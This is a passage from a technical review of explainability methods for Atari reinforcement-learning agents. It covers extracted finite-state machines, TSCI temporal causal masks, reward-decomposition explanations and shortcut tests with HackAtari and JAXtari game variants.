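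The Boxing results contain the same contradiction within a single study. The full machine has no decision points, which suggests an agent that ignores the screen, but the minimal version has 19 states, all of them decision points. The Bowling results differ between studies. With bottlenecks of the same size, Koul and colleagues found one kind of observation, while Danesh and colleagues found 552, or 12 after minimisation. Both machines scored 60. The two groups trained slightly different networks, so both results could be right, but then "ignores the screen" applies to only one trained network, not to Bowling agents in general.

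Both rules make the same moves in the only game on which they are tested, so the score can't show which reading of Pong is correct. To tell the two readings apart, an experimenter has to create a combination of screen and memory that the recording lacks, for instance by pausing the original agent and giving it the memory vector from one moment with the screen from another. If the agent's action follows the screen, the first reading is right about that moment, and if it follows the memory, the second is, though the action may well depend on both.

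Statistical measures of memory use have a similar problem. In a game that repeats exactly, an old frame can predict the next action just because it predicts everything that happens next. *Memory Lens* (2016) estimated how much information each of the last four frames carries about the action, using 10,000 recorded games from each of 49 trained deep Q-networks. Those agents chose 5 per cent of their actions at random, so the games varied somewhat.

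### What sticky actions change

Fixed action sequences do well in many deterministic Atari games. Machado and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the Brute, their algorithm for finding good action sequences, beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

Sticky actions, with their repeat probability of 0.25, spoil such sequences by making the timing unreliable. The average delay is only a third of a frame, and an agent that watches the screen can usually correct for it. A fixed sequence can't, and its errors build up. The chance that 20 successive changes of action all take effect at once is

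$$0.75^{20} \approx 0.003,$$

or about 0.3 per cent.

Other kinds of randomness are less effective. Many researchers vary the starting position by having the agent do nothing for up to 30 steps at the beginning of each game. Machado and colleagues point out that this has no effect in Freeway and that every game is still deterministic afterwards. *First return, then explore* (2020) notes that an agent can then still rely on moves timed to the exact frame, which no human player could reproduce reliably.

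Randomness during training can also change what an agent learns. Machado and colleagues reproduce results from Hausknecht and Stone for HyperNEAT, which evolves networks. Networks evolved in deterministic games did much worse once the games became slightly random. Networks evolved with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but were more robust to the changes. An explanation of an agent trained without sticky actions may therefore not apply to one trained with them.

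After Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions in 2017, several well-known explanation studies still used only deterministic games, including those by Koul and colleagues, Danesh and colleagues, and Atrey and colleagues. The temporal method of Shi and colleagues depends on such games. Determinism is a serious weakness in a test of whether an agent needs to see the screen. The simplest remedy would be to run the original agent and its pruned machine side by side with sticky actions. If only the pruned machine fails, the deleted branches were useful.

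Open-loop control can also work well outside Atari. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) let agents in DeepMind Control use observations to choose their first 15 actions, then generated the rest without any. Simple repeating sequences did well in tasks such as running and walking, where the right movements are periodic.

### Random games and later methods

Danesh and colleagues also tried their method on stochastic versions of Atari, but the resulting machines were not easy to analyse. The sequences of states from different games overlapped a little, but most states appeared in only one sequence. They suggest that the method may be inadequate, for example because the bottleneck networks assign different states to situations that the agent treats alike. Or, they suggest, the agents may really store many fixed patterns and follow whichever one best matches the current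 situation.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. An agent that follows stored patterns should make poor moves when a new situation resembles an old one but requires a different response. The Breakout agents that Foley and colleagues tested mostly don't fit this description, since the better-trained one could clear the level from almost any launch angle. But those agents had no memory and learned by a different algorithm, so the question remains open for recurrent agents.

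Recent work has concentrated on the first explanation. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues point out in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that with Koul and colleagues' rounding, the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of units. With 64 units of three values each, there are $3^{64}$ possible states, or about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$. Their own method fixes the number of states in advance and trains a second network to imitate the agent within that limit.

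On seven planning problems with random events and hidden information, three states were enough to nearly match the original agents. In one drone problem, the chance of success fell from 0.61 to 0.58. The gap was sometimes larger in a harder set of problems. In the one examined closely, removing the rounding eliminated the gap, so the limit on memory had caused it. All these problems supply observations as ready-made symbols, which avoids the difficulty of deciding which Atari screens count as the same.

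Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, go further and prove that some extracted machines are correct. They trained small networks on records of what hand-written programs read and did, without showing the programs' internal state. They then extracted finite-state machines for tasks such as binary addition and proved them equivalent to the original programs on inputs of any length. Functional pruning can't guarantee this because it checks only the score in the games it runs. The proofs are possible because the machines read one symbol at a time from a small set of symbols and the correct program is known, neither of which is true for an agent playing Seaquest.

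*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokio, 2026) prunes policies that are already decision trees, and keeps each edit only if a statistical test finds that it lowers the return by no more than an allowed margin. This makes the comparison of scores more rigorous, but a simpler policy that scores as well is still only evidence of what is sufficient for the task.

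The same gap between what a task needs and what an agent uses exists for memory. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, gave agents recurrent layers with fixed random weights. These agents could recall information over hundreds of steps, and on most tasks they performed about as well as agents with trained memories. A memory vector can therefore hold a usable record of the past without being trained to, so finding such a record is weak evidence that the agent learned to store it.

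Conversely, an agent may use memory that it doesn't need. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced ten Atari-style games in two versions, one that shows everything relevant and one that hides part of it. Both have random starts and random events, so a memorised sequence of actions is of little use. The researchers calculated how strongly the value estimate at the end of a game responded to small changes in each earlier observation. In the fully visible version, only the latest observation should matter, but with every type of memory they tested, much of the response was to older observations. They also found that unfamiliar observations could disturb an agent's choices long afterwards. Similarly, a Pong machine that needs no memory doesn't show that the agent it was derived from was unaffected by its own memory.

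## A temporal causal method tested on Enduro and Seaquest

The finite-state machines showed how little of the screen an agent needs to repeat a known game, but not which earlier observations affected a given move. Shi and colleagues designed their 2021 temporal-spatial causal interpretation (TSCI) model to identify those observations. It draws a heat map for each frame in the agent's input, and they describe the bright regions as causes of the agent's long-term behaviour. Most of their evidence comes from Atari, particularly the racing game Enduro and the submarine game Seaquest.

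### Causes as help towards the best action

Shi and colleagues adapt Granger's predictive notion of cause. They treat the agent's input as a set of features, such as a car in Enduro. Each feature covers its object in all the stacked frames, so removing the car removes it from every frame. A set of features causes a sequence of actions if the agent predicts better actions with all the available information than it does without those features.

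"Better" means closer to the best possible action $a_t^*$ and the best possible value $v_t^*$. Write $X_t$ for the whole input at step $t$, $X_t^{-S}$ for the input without the features in $S$, $\pi$ for the policy and $v$ for the value estimate. With a distance $L$ between actions and a small weight $\alpha$, the agent's error on the whole input is

$$e_t = L(a_t^*, \pi(X_t)) + \alpha\,|v_t^* - v(X_t)|.$$

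The error without $S$, written $e_t^{-S}$, replaces $\pi(X_t)$ and $v(X_t)$ with $\pi(X_t^{-S})$ and $v(X_t^{-S})$. The contribution of $S$ is the discounted sum of the differences:

$$\Delta(S) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\,(e_t^{-S} - e_t).$$

If this is positive, at least one feature in $S$ is a cause. An Atari policy gives a probability for each action, so $L$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

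Suppose the best action in Enduro is to steer left, and moving probability between any two actions counts equally. Leaving value estimates aside, the agent's error is then the total probability it gives to actions other than left. It gives left a probability of 0.8 with the whole screen, 0.3 without the car ahead and 0.9 without the mountains, so its errors are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Hiding the car raises the error by 0.5, so the car is a cause. Hiding the mountains lowers it by 0.1, so the mountains don't count as a cause, even though they changed what the agent did. The definition therefore includes features that help the agent act well but excludes distractions that make it act badly.

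Nobody knows the best action in most Atari positions, so Shi and colleagues remove it from the formula. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the best action to the agent's action without $S$ is no greater than the distance from the best action to its usual action plus the distance between the agent's two actions. The same holds for the values, which gives

$$\Delta(S) \le \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \Bigl( L\bigl(\pi(X_t^{-S}), \pi(X_t)\bigr) + \alpha\,\bigl|v(X_t^{-S}) - v(X_t)\bigr| \Bigr).$$

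The right-hand side compares the agent only with itself and can't be negative. If it is zero, $\Delta(S)$ is zero or less, and nothing in $S$ counts as a cause. The method therefore looks for the largest set of features whose removal leaves the agent's actions and value estimates unchanged.

With this step, the method should now keep the mountains, because hiding them moves the probability of "left" from 0.8 to 0.9, which makes the right-hand side 0.1. This improves the explanation, since people also want to know why an agent makes mistakes. But the formula only measures how much intervening on pixels changes the output, so it retains little of Granger's idea.

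### Learning which pixels to keep

An Atari screen doesn't come divided into features, and objects move from frame to frame. Shi and colleagues therefore train a second network to produce a mask $g(X_t)$, which gives each pixel in each frame a number between 0 (hidden) and 1 (fully visible). Multiplying the input by the mask, pixel by pixel, gives the masked input $\tilde X_t = X_t \odot g(X_t)$. Training minimises

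$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \Bigl( L\bigl(\pi(\tilde X_t), \pi(X_t)\bigr) + \alpha\,\bigl|v(\tilde X_t) - v(X_t)\bigr| \Bigr) - \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T} \lVert 1 - g(X_t) \rVert_1.$$

The first sum is the bound from above. The second is a sparsity term that adds up how much of the picture the mask hides, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours hiding more. Without this term, the best mask would leave everything visible. Adding it makes a small change in behaviour acceptable if the mask hides enough pixels, so the mask may still hide the mountains.

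Training has two stages. First, the researchers record the inputs, actions and value estimates of an agent already trained with PPO as it plays 10,000 episodes of 64 steps, each about 4.3 seconds long at the usual 15 decisions a second. They then train the mask network on these 640,000 steps. The network is a U-Net, an image segmentation design in which an encoder condenses the picture and a decoder builds a full-sized map from the result. The encoder is the agent's own image-processing part and stays fixed, so only the decoder is trained.

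TSCI takes much of its design from an earlier method, SSINet. *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2020) trained SSINet's mask on 50,000 separate pairs of situation and action. The training minimised the squared change in the policy's output plus a penalty on visible pixels, which has the same effect as a reward for hidden ones. SSINet applied a single mask to all four Atari frames, so it could not rank the frames. TSCI can rank them, and it also compares value estimates and adds up errors over a whole episode.

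### Where the past enters the objective

For an agent without memory, summing the errors over 64 steps is only a way of averaging over training examples. The sum doesn't connect early observations with late actions, because each term compares two outputs for the same recorded moment. Hiding a car at step 10, for example, can't change the input at step 11, which is already recorded.

The discount factor affects the masks but adds no causal information. It shrinks the error term at later steps without changing the reward for hiding pixels. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error at the last step counts $0.99^{63} \approx 0.53$ times as much as one at the first. Screens that mostly occur late in the recordings will therefore tend to get sparser masks, regardless of how the agent uses them.

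Within this objective, an earlier observation can affect a later action through the four-frame stack, which covers about 0.2 seconds, or through the agent's memory vector. The agent has a memory vector because Shi and colleagues' main design includes a recurrent layer, a gated recurrent unit (GRU). If training runs the agent through a masked episode from the start, hiding an object at step 10 changes the memory and can raise the error at step 30. But the equations don't define this effect, because the policy in the equations is a function of the current stack, with no memory vector. Even if they did define it, the mask at step 10 would combine the object's effects on all later steps, so it could not single out the object as a cause of the move at step 30.

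Memory also makes the maps of the frame stack harder to interpret. In Shi and colleagues' Enduro example, the other cars are bright in the last two frames and fade in the older ones, which they describe as declining importance for the current decision. But a recurrent agent already processed each older frame when it was the newest, so a car in an older frame may be dim either because the agent no longer needs that information or because the memory vector already contains it.

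### New agents trained on the selected pixels

Shi and colleagues compared TSCI with other methods by training new policies that received only the pixels each method selected. The scores are averages over five training runs. The SSINet row below comes from the 2020 study and does not appear in the 2021 comparison.

| Method that selected the pixels | Enduro | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| TSCI | 2,903 | 2,517 |
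| SSINet | 2,755 | 2,357 |
| SARFA | 2,369 | 2,085 |
| Blurring | 1,741 | 1,830 |
| Gradient | 819 | 836 |

The scores for blurring and gradients are the same in both studies, apart from decimals, so the 2021 comparison probably reused them. If the set-ups were otherwise the same, SSINet's scores are the most useful for judging TSCI's temporal objective. TSCI beat SSINet by about 5 per cent in Enduro and 7 per cent in Seaquest. SSINet's gain over blurring was 87 per cent of TSCI's in Enduro and 77 per cent in Seaquest, so most of the improvement came from learning a mask at all. Without figures for the variation between runs, it is hard to know whether the rest is more than chance.

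Retraining makes sense because a network that does worse on altered images may have lost information or may just be reacting to unfamiliar artefacts. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", to address this problem. Training on the altered images gives a network a chance to get used to them, but it also produces a different network. A high score in Shi and colleagues' test therefore shows that the selected pixels are enough to learn the game, but the original agent may have used other pixels to play it.

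The mask can also reveal information about what it hides, because the mask network receives the whole screen. If the mask brightened the left edge of the road whenever the original agent was about to steer left, a new policy could learn to follow the mask. Sharpness may also affect the scores. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in ROAR scores linked to the blurriness of the maps, and TSCI's maps are much sharper than those of the other methods in the 2021 comparison.

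### Playing on with a masked screen

Another test compares the games the original agent plays with the full input to those it plays with the masked input. Shi and colleagues also trained two masks with the same network design but different objectives. One used the objective from CXPlain, an earlier method that applies Granger's idea without accounting for time. The other used imitation learning, which treats the agent's action as a label to predict. Both masks learned from separate steps instead of whole episodes.

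All three masks preserved the score over seven evaluation episodes. TSCI had lower errors on the other measures, which were the undiscounted bound, the difference in action probabilities and the squared difference in value estimates. The result on the bound is weak evidence because TSCI's training minimises almost the same quantity. The value measure treats two very different positions as identical if the agent values them equally. The difference in action probabilities is more informative because, in evaluation but not in training, hiding something can change what the agent receives later. A small early mistake therefore changes the course of the masked game, and the differences grow.

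On average, the masked agent scored at least as high as the original. In the 2020 study, it beat the original on nine of ten maps in the driving simulator Duckietown. Shi and colleagues take such results as a sign that the mask removes only irrelevant background. But if removing the background improves the agent's driving, the background had been affecting its actions. A complete account of what causes those actions would also reproduce the agent's mistakes.

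### Sufficient frames and necessary frames

A set of frames is sufficient if the agent acts the same way with only those frames visible. A frame is necessary if hiding only that frame changes the action. TSCI's objective is to find a small sufficient set, which may omit real causes.

Suppose an object appears at positions 10, 12, 14 and 16 in the four frames, and the agent moves to the object's predicted next position. Its network calculates the speed between each pair of neighbouring visible frames, averages these speeds and extrapolates from the last visible position at that average speed.

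| Input | Average speed | Predicted next position |
|---|---|---|
| All four frames | 2 | 18 |
| Only frames 3 and 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Only frames 1 and 4 | 2 | 18 |
| All except frame 4 | 2 | 18 |
| All four, with the object at 4 instead of 10 in frame 1 | 4 | 20 |

Any two frames are enough to make the prediction, so no single frame is necessary. The sparsity term would lead TSCI to keep one pair and hide the other two frames, perhaps including frame 1. But changing the object's position in frame 1 moves the prediction from 18 to 20, so frame 1 is a cause in the interventional sense. Hiding a frame can miss this effect because the prediction can be calculated from the remaining frames, whereas a frame with changed contents is still used in the calculation.

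The formal definition has the opposite problem, since it leaves the causal set empty if each frame counts as a feature. Shi and colleagues require that removing any part of the set by itself increase the error, but removing any single one of the four frames does not. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* raises a similar difficulty for ROAR, where accuracy can stay high after features are removed because the inputs are redundant.

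Shi and colleagues found signs of this redundancy themselves. When they hid parts of frame 3 or frame 4 and trained a new mask for the same agent, some of the brightness moved to earlier frames. They describe this as the agent shifting its attention. The agent had not been retrained, so it must already have been able to use those earlier frames, even though the first mask left them dim. They also caution that dim frames may still be important and that the brightness depends on $\beta$.

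### Hiding frames one to four

Shi and colleagues tested the role of time most directly by hiding parts of chosen frames throughout a game and recording the agent's score. The frames are numbered from 1, the oldest, to 4, the newest.

| Frames with parts hidden | Effect on the score | Age of the newest intact frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 alone | No obvious drop | Current |
| 1, 2 and 3 | A drop, but no dramatic collapse | Current |
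| 4 | A larger drop than for any other single frame | 1 decision |
| 3 and 4 | A clear drop | 2 decisions |
| 2, 3 and 4 | Close to collapse | 3 decisions |
| All four | Close to collapse | None |

They conclude that the agent depends both on the newest frame and on what they call temporal dependence, the link between sightings of the same object in successive frames. The last column suggests that much of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is delay. Each decision lasts four screen frames, so hiding an object in frame 4 makes the agent's latest view of it about 0.07 seconds old. The delay rises to 0.13 seconds when the object is hidden in frames 3 and 4, and to 0.2 seconds when it is hidden in frames 2, 3 and 4. The score falls as the delay grows. A driver in Enduro would have trouble with a delayed picture even with perfect information about speed.

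Hiding frames 1, 2 and 3 causes no delay. A recurrent agent can still infer motion, because it sees each frame intact once, when that frame is the newest, and can store what it needs. The moderate result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the memory vector contained.

The agent had also not been trained on frames with missing parts. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) shows how much this can matter, using two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. As random parts of the pictures disappeared, the convolutional network ResNet-50 quickly changed its answers, while a vision transformer kept its answers even when large parts were missing. Both had lost the same information, so the difference came from how the networks handle blank areas. Like ResNet-50, Atari agents usually process images with convolutional layers.

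Hausknecht and Stone trained agents on nine ordinary Atari games and then tested them on flickering versions, in which the screen sometimes went blank. Scores fell considerably, though less for the recurrent agent than for DQN. But a recurrent agent trained on Flickering Pong from the start played it well. One game isn't conclusive, but the result suggests that part of the drop in scores came from unfamiliarity with the flickering.

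Shi and colleagues reply in effect that hiding background does no harm, since the agent plays as well with TSCI's masks. But those masks were trained to leave the agent's output unchanged, and nothing ensured the same for the parts hidden in the frame test. Multiplying a pixel by zero also turns it black, and black can mean something in a game. In the 2020 study, an important feature in Tennis was already black, so the researchers had to brighten every pixel slightly before the method would work.

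### Stack size and memory

Shi and colleagues next trained one kind of agent without memory and four kinds with a recurrent layer, which used stacks of one, two, three or four frames. The recurrent agents did better with more frames, and the agent without memory did about as well as the best of them. In TSCI's maps of the one-frame agent, nearly all the brightness fell on the current frame, where even the background was brighter than the lane markings in earlier frames. Shi and colleagues conclude that a recurrent layer alone does not capture enough of the past and that vision-based agents generally need stacked frames as well.

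That conclusion is too broad, because Hausknecht and Stone's one-frame recurrent agent roughly matched DQN overall. A narrower conclusion is that these recurrent layers, trained this way, did not learn to use the past well. The success of the agent without memory also suggests that four frames were enough for the task, so it is a poor task for studying longer memory.

Comparing scores also mixes two effects that Wang and colleagues measure separately in POPGym Arcade. The observability gap is the score an agent with memory loses when part of the game is hidden. Memory bias is the change in score from adding memory when everything is visible and memory should be unnecessary. Two memory designs, GDN and MinGRU, had almost the same average score on the partly visible games (0.469 and 0.471), but GDN's gap was 0.090 smaller and its bias was 0.091 worse. GDN recovered hidden information better,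 but adding it to the network harmed performance more in other ways. A one-frame agent in Shi and colleagues' experiment could have scored badly for either reason.

These experiments provide some support for one of the three kinds of temporal causal claim, the kind about earlier frames in the input. Hiding frames shows that recent images matter, but not that the agent would have acted differently if an object had arrived from another direction. The experiments don't test claims about stored memories, because they never change the memory vector while holding the screen fixed. They also don't test claims about what the agent expects, because preserving a value estimate doesn't show that the agent expects a particular event.

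### The comparison with Duckietown

To see whether TSCI works outside Atari, Shi and colleagues applied it to lane-following in Duckietown and visually compared the maps with those from Enduro, another driving task. They report that the method found causal features in both, with slight differences in brightness. They did not measure which frames mattered in either task.

The 2020 study used Duckietown more thoroughly. The researchers marked the right edge line and the dashed centre line as the "true" features, then measured how much of these lines a mask kept and how much of the background it removed. They varied the sparsity of the masks for one agent and compared the product of the two measures with the agent's return. The $R^2$ was 0.50 to 0.76 on four maps, so masks that kept the lines and removed the background generally went with better driving. However, the researchers chose the lines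 because human drivers use them. The result shows that the lines are useful for the task, but a faithful mask for an agent that relied on the grass verge would score low.

Each input in that study was a single camera image, so explaining one of the policy's decisions didn't involve earlier frames. But the failures developed over time. On an unfamiliar bend beside grass and a lake, the mask gradually moved from the edge line to the scenery, and the car got stuck. Each small error changed the next camera image, which led to further errors. A map of one image can't show how these errors built up, but a sequence of maps may help a researcher find where they began.

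### Tracing a decision back through memory

Wang and colleagues' gradient measure does include memory, because it follows the effect of each earlier observation $o_t$ through every update of the memory vector to the action values at step $n$. The share of observation $t$ is

$$\delta(t) = \frac{\sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_t} Q_n(a) \rVert_1}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} \sum_a \lVert \nabla_{o_i} Q_n(a) \rVert_1},$$

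where $Q_n(a)$ is the value of action $a$ at step $n$. If the responses to three observations have strengths 1, 1 and 2, their shares are 25, 25 and 50 per cent. TSCI has no such figure for one earlier observation and one later decision. Like other gradient measures, though, it covers only tiny changes.

Wang and colleagues therefore also changed the history. In recorded games of BattleShip, MineSweeper and CartPole, they shuffled the first few observations and left the later ones unchanged. The shuffled images were all real, so the image-processing layers received no unfamiliar images, and any effect on later outputs had to come through memory. The action values and choices changed, which is good evidence that stored information affects later decisions. TSCI's experiments don't provide such evidence. Shuffling changes many things at once, though, so it doesn't show which stored item mattered.

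### Explaining a decision by expected rewards

Other recent methods explain an action by its expected consequences. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* groups them by the outcome they report, which may be a later state, a reward or a sequence of actions. Ruggeri and Russo (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, predict the expected outcome at each future step up to a fixed horizon. Their method also works for actions the agent would not choose, so a user can compare the likely consequences of two options.

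Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, apply a similar idea to Atari. They replace a DQN's single value for each action with a list of expected rewards:

$$\bigl(\mathbb{E}[R_t],\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}],\ \dots,\ \gamma^{N-1}\mathbb{E}[R_{t+N-1}],\ \text{all later rewards}\bigr).$$

The list adds up to the usual value. In the paper's example, a drone can go up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the values are close, at 3.26 for going up and 3.52 for going down. The lists are (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) for up and (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) for down, which show that the coins come sooner and so lose less to discounting.

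Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents to produce lists of expected future rewards and found little effect on performance in Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. Their explanations covered the next 40 steps, or about 2.7 seconds at the usual rate. In one Space Invaders position, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps. In a Breakout position, heat maps for the next step's reward highlighted the ball, while heat maps for the reward 40 steps away gave more weight to the bricks. In Seaquest, the agent expected a reward sooner if it fired than if it waited. The two forecasts then converged, presumably because the agent would fire a moment later anyway.

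The retrained agent adds up each list of predicted rewards and takes the action with the highest total, so these predictions are closer to a cause of the action than an actor-critic agent's value estimate is. Raising one predicted reward for another action enough would change the agent's choice. But only the totals affect the choice, so two lists with the same sum and different timing have the same effect. A predicted reward also need not represent a particular brick or alien. Because the method requires retraining, the explanation applies to the new agent, which may play somewhat differently from the original.

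In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether such forecasts help people. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. They then asked 100 participants to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of one situation.

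| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar training situation | 53.0% |
| Summary of the next 40 expected rewards | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The reward forecasts helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, for which accuracy was 50.5 per cent. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it by the minus signs. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance. The video was the most useful explanation overall, although it shows only what the agent did on a similar occasion, not what its network computed.

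## Misleading cues in Atari: the opponent's paddle and the previous action

Towers and colleagues could mark their participants' answers right or wrong because they had given each agent its goal. Researchers can test an explanation similarly when they know an agent has learned a shortcut, since a good explanation should reveal it. Two shortcuts in Atari can be used for this test. In Pong, agents can follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. When a game has the previous action printed on the screen, agents that learn by imitation tend to repeat it.

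### The opponent's paddle

Pong's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured a correlation above 0.99 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

They noticed this while studying agents they call SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), which make every decision through quantities that people can name:

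$$s_t \rightarrow \Omega_t \rightarrow \Gamma_t \rightarrow a_t.$$

From the recent frames $s_t$, SCoBots extract a list of objects $\Omega_t$ with properties such as position, size and colour. Fixed formulas turn these into relations $\Gamma_t$, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and the agent uses the relations to choose its action $a_t$. Delfosse and colleagues trained a small neural network to make this choice, then converted it into a decision tree so that people can read the comparisons behind each move. On nine Atari games, SCoBots did about as well as ordinary agents that play from pixels, though they needed extra rewards to do so on some games.

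In one Pong position, the tree based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent is a more reliable cue because the ball flickers. That explanation makes sense for agents that play from pixels, but less obviously so for these SCoBots, which took object positions from the game's memory.

Two altered versions of Pong test whether agents rely on the opponent's paddle. In NoEnemy, the opponent is invisible but keeps playing. In LazyEnemy, it stands still after returning the ball. SCoBots and pixel-based agents trained on ordinary Pong both scored about as badly as random play on NoEnemy.

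NoEnemy is in effect a pixel intervention, so an agent might fail there only because it has never seen a screen without an opponent. LazyEnemy is a state intervention that keeps both paddles visible, although the opponent is now in places it would rarely be with the ball in that position. An agent that fails in both versions is probably using the opponent's position. It may also be using the ball, because an agent that combined the two cues would score lower too. A more direct test would record whether the agent's paddle follows the moving ball or stays level with the motionless opponent.

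Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects and trained it again. The new agent could play both ordinary Pong and NoEnemy, so an agent doesn't need to see the opponent to win. They had been able to identify the right repair from the SCoBot's decision tree. For the pixel-based agents, the only evidence of a shortcut is their scores in the altered games.

### Altering a game through its memory

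The object lists came from OCAtari, which extends the idea behind AtariARI. The software reads each object's position, colour, orientation and visibility from the bytes of the console's memory that determine them, and produces a list of objects alongside the usual image. *HackAtari* overwrites those bytes to change the game. In Freeway, for example, cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move and cells 77 to 86 hold their colours.

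Finding the right memory cell to change takes an experiment. In Pong, cells 21 and 50 both hold the position of the opponent's paddle, so an observer can track it from either one. But only overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle, because the game ignores a new value in cell 50 and replaces it at the next step. To make the opponent lazy, HackAtari compares the ball's position at successive steps and, while the ball is heading for the agent, keeps writing the opponent's old position back into memory.

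### How agents and people coped with altered games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 32 HackAtari variants of 17 games. Most variants were meant to be as easy as the original game or easier. The pixel-based agents used DQN, three later relatives of it (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), PPO or IMPALA (an actor-critic method designed for training on many machines). The other agents, including SCoBots, were object-based. Most agents had trained for 200 million frames of the original game. Each then played 30 games per variant, with sticky actions and no further training.

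For comparison, 160 people recruited online completed a study of 15 games, and the analysis kept 128 of them. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. These are some of the average scores, before and after the change:

| Game and change | PPO | i-DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 19 → −18 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
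| Freeway, cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Boxing, player recoloured red | 99 → −1 | 96 → −2 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Kangaroo, dangers removed | 13,525 → 0 | 14,269 → 15 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,667 → 328 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 3,225 → 1,037 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

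Every algorithm did worse on the variants overall, while people improved on 13 of the 15 games. Blüml and colleagues measured each change in relation to random play:

$$PC = \frac{(M_{\text{mod}} - R_{\text{mod}}) - (M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}|},$$

where $M$ is a player's score and $R$ the score of random play, in the modified and original games. Random play scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong, so the change is −85 per cent for PPO, −10 per cent for IMPALA and +55 per cent for people. In points, the people's improvement was only 3, and they still lost heavily. The PPO agent ended up almost level with them. The measure is useful for finding agents that depend on something in the original game, but it doesn't rank the players.

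Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variants in the human comparison partly because most agents did badly on them, so the comparison also exaggerates how often agents fail. The human players all played the original game first, so some of their improvement may come from practice.

The paper's title makes a claim about human intelligence, but its result covers only agents that learned a single game by reinforcement learning and then had to play an altered version without practice. The people in the comparison had a lifetime of other experience. Despite the drop in Pong, such networks can learn to beat a lazy opponent if they train against it. In the earlier tests for *HackAtari*, PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong scored −12.6 against the lazy opponent, while those trained against it scored 18.1.

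Even in ordinary Pong, agents don't always learn the shortcut. When the opponent became lazy, IMPALA's score hardly changed, and the score of PPO agents that received images with the background masked out fell only from 18 to 12. The paper describes the PPO agents' network in two different ways, so it is hard to tell whether IMPALA's network or its training algorithm made the difference.

A lower score can have causes other than a misleading cue. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues had found in their SCoBot study that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Agents learn to stay there and punch, and they earn nothing once the monkeys are gone. They fail because they learned to maximize a score that doesn't match the game's story, whereas the Pong agents had the right goal but relied on an unreliable sign of where the ball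 was.

Conversely, an agent can pass such a test without understanding anything. Koul and colleagues' Freeway machine, which moves up at every step, would presumably do very well if all the cars were stopped.

### Games rewritten for experiments

HackAtari can change only what the console keeps in its memory, so it can't move the ladders in Kangaroo, which are fixed in the game's program. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by rewriting more than 45 Atari games in JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing. The approach resembles Toybox but covers many more games. Researchers can move the ladders, change the rules or adjust any variable between two steps of play.

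JAXtari also stores the random number key as part of the game's state. An experimenter can therefore copy a state, change one object in the copy and run both versions with the same key, which makes it easier to attribute a difference between the runs to that change. JAXtari is fast enough to train a PPO agent from pixels for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor.

Delfosse and colleagues aimed for similar behaviour and learning curves in the rewritten games, not exact copies. They warn that an agent trained in one system can't simply be moved to the other, so a researcher who wants to explain an existing ALE agent still needs ALE. In the group's tests on 15 games, PPO agents trained on the standard JAXtari versions also tended to do worse when the game changed.

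### Copying the previous action

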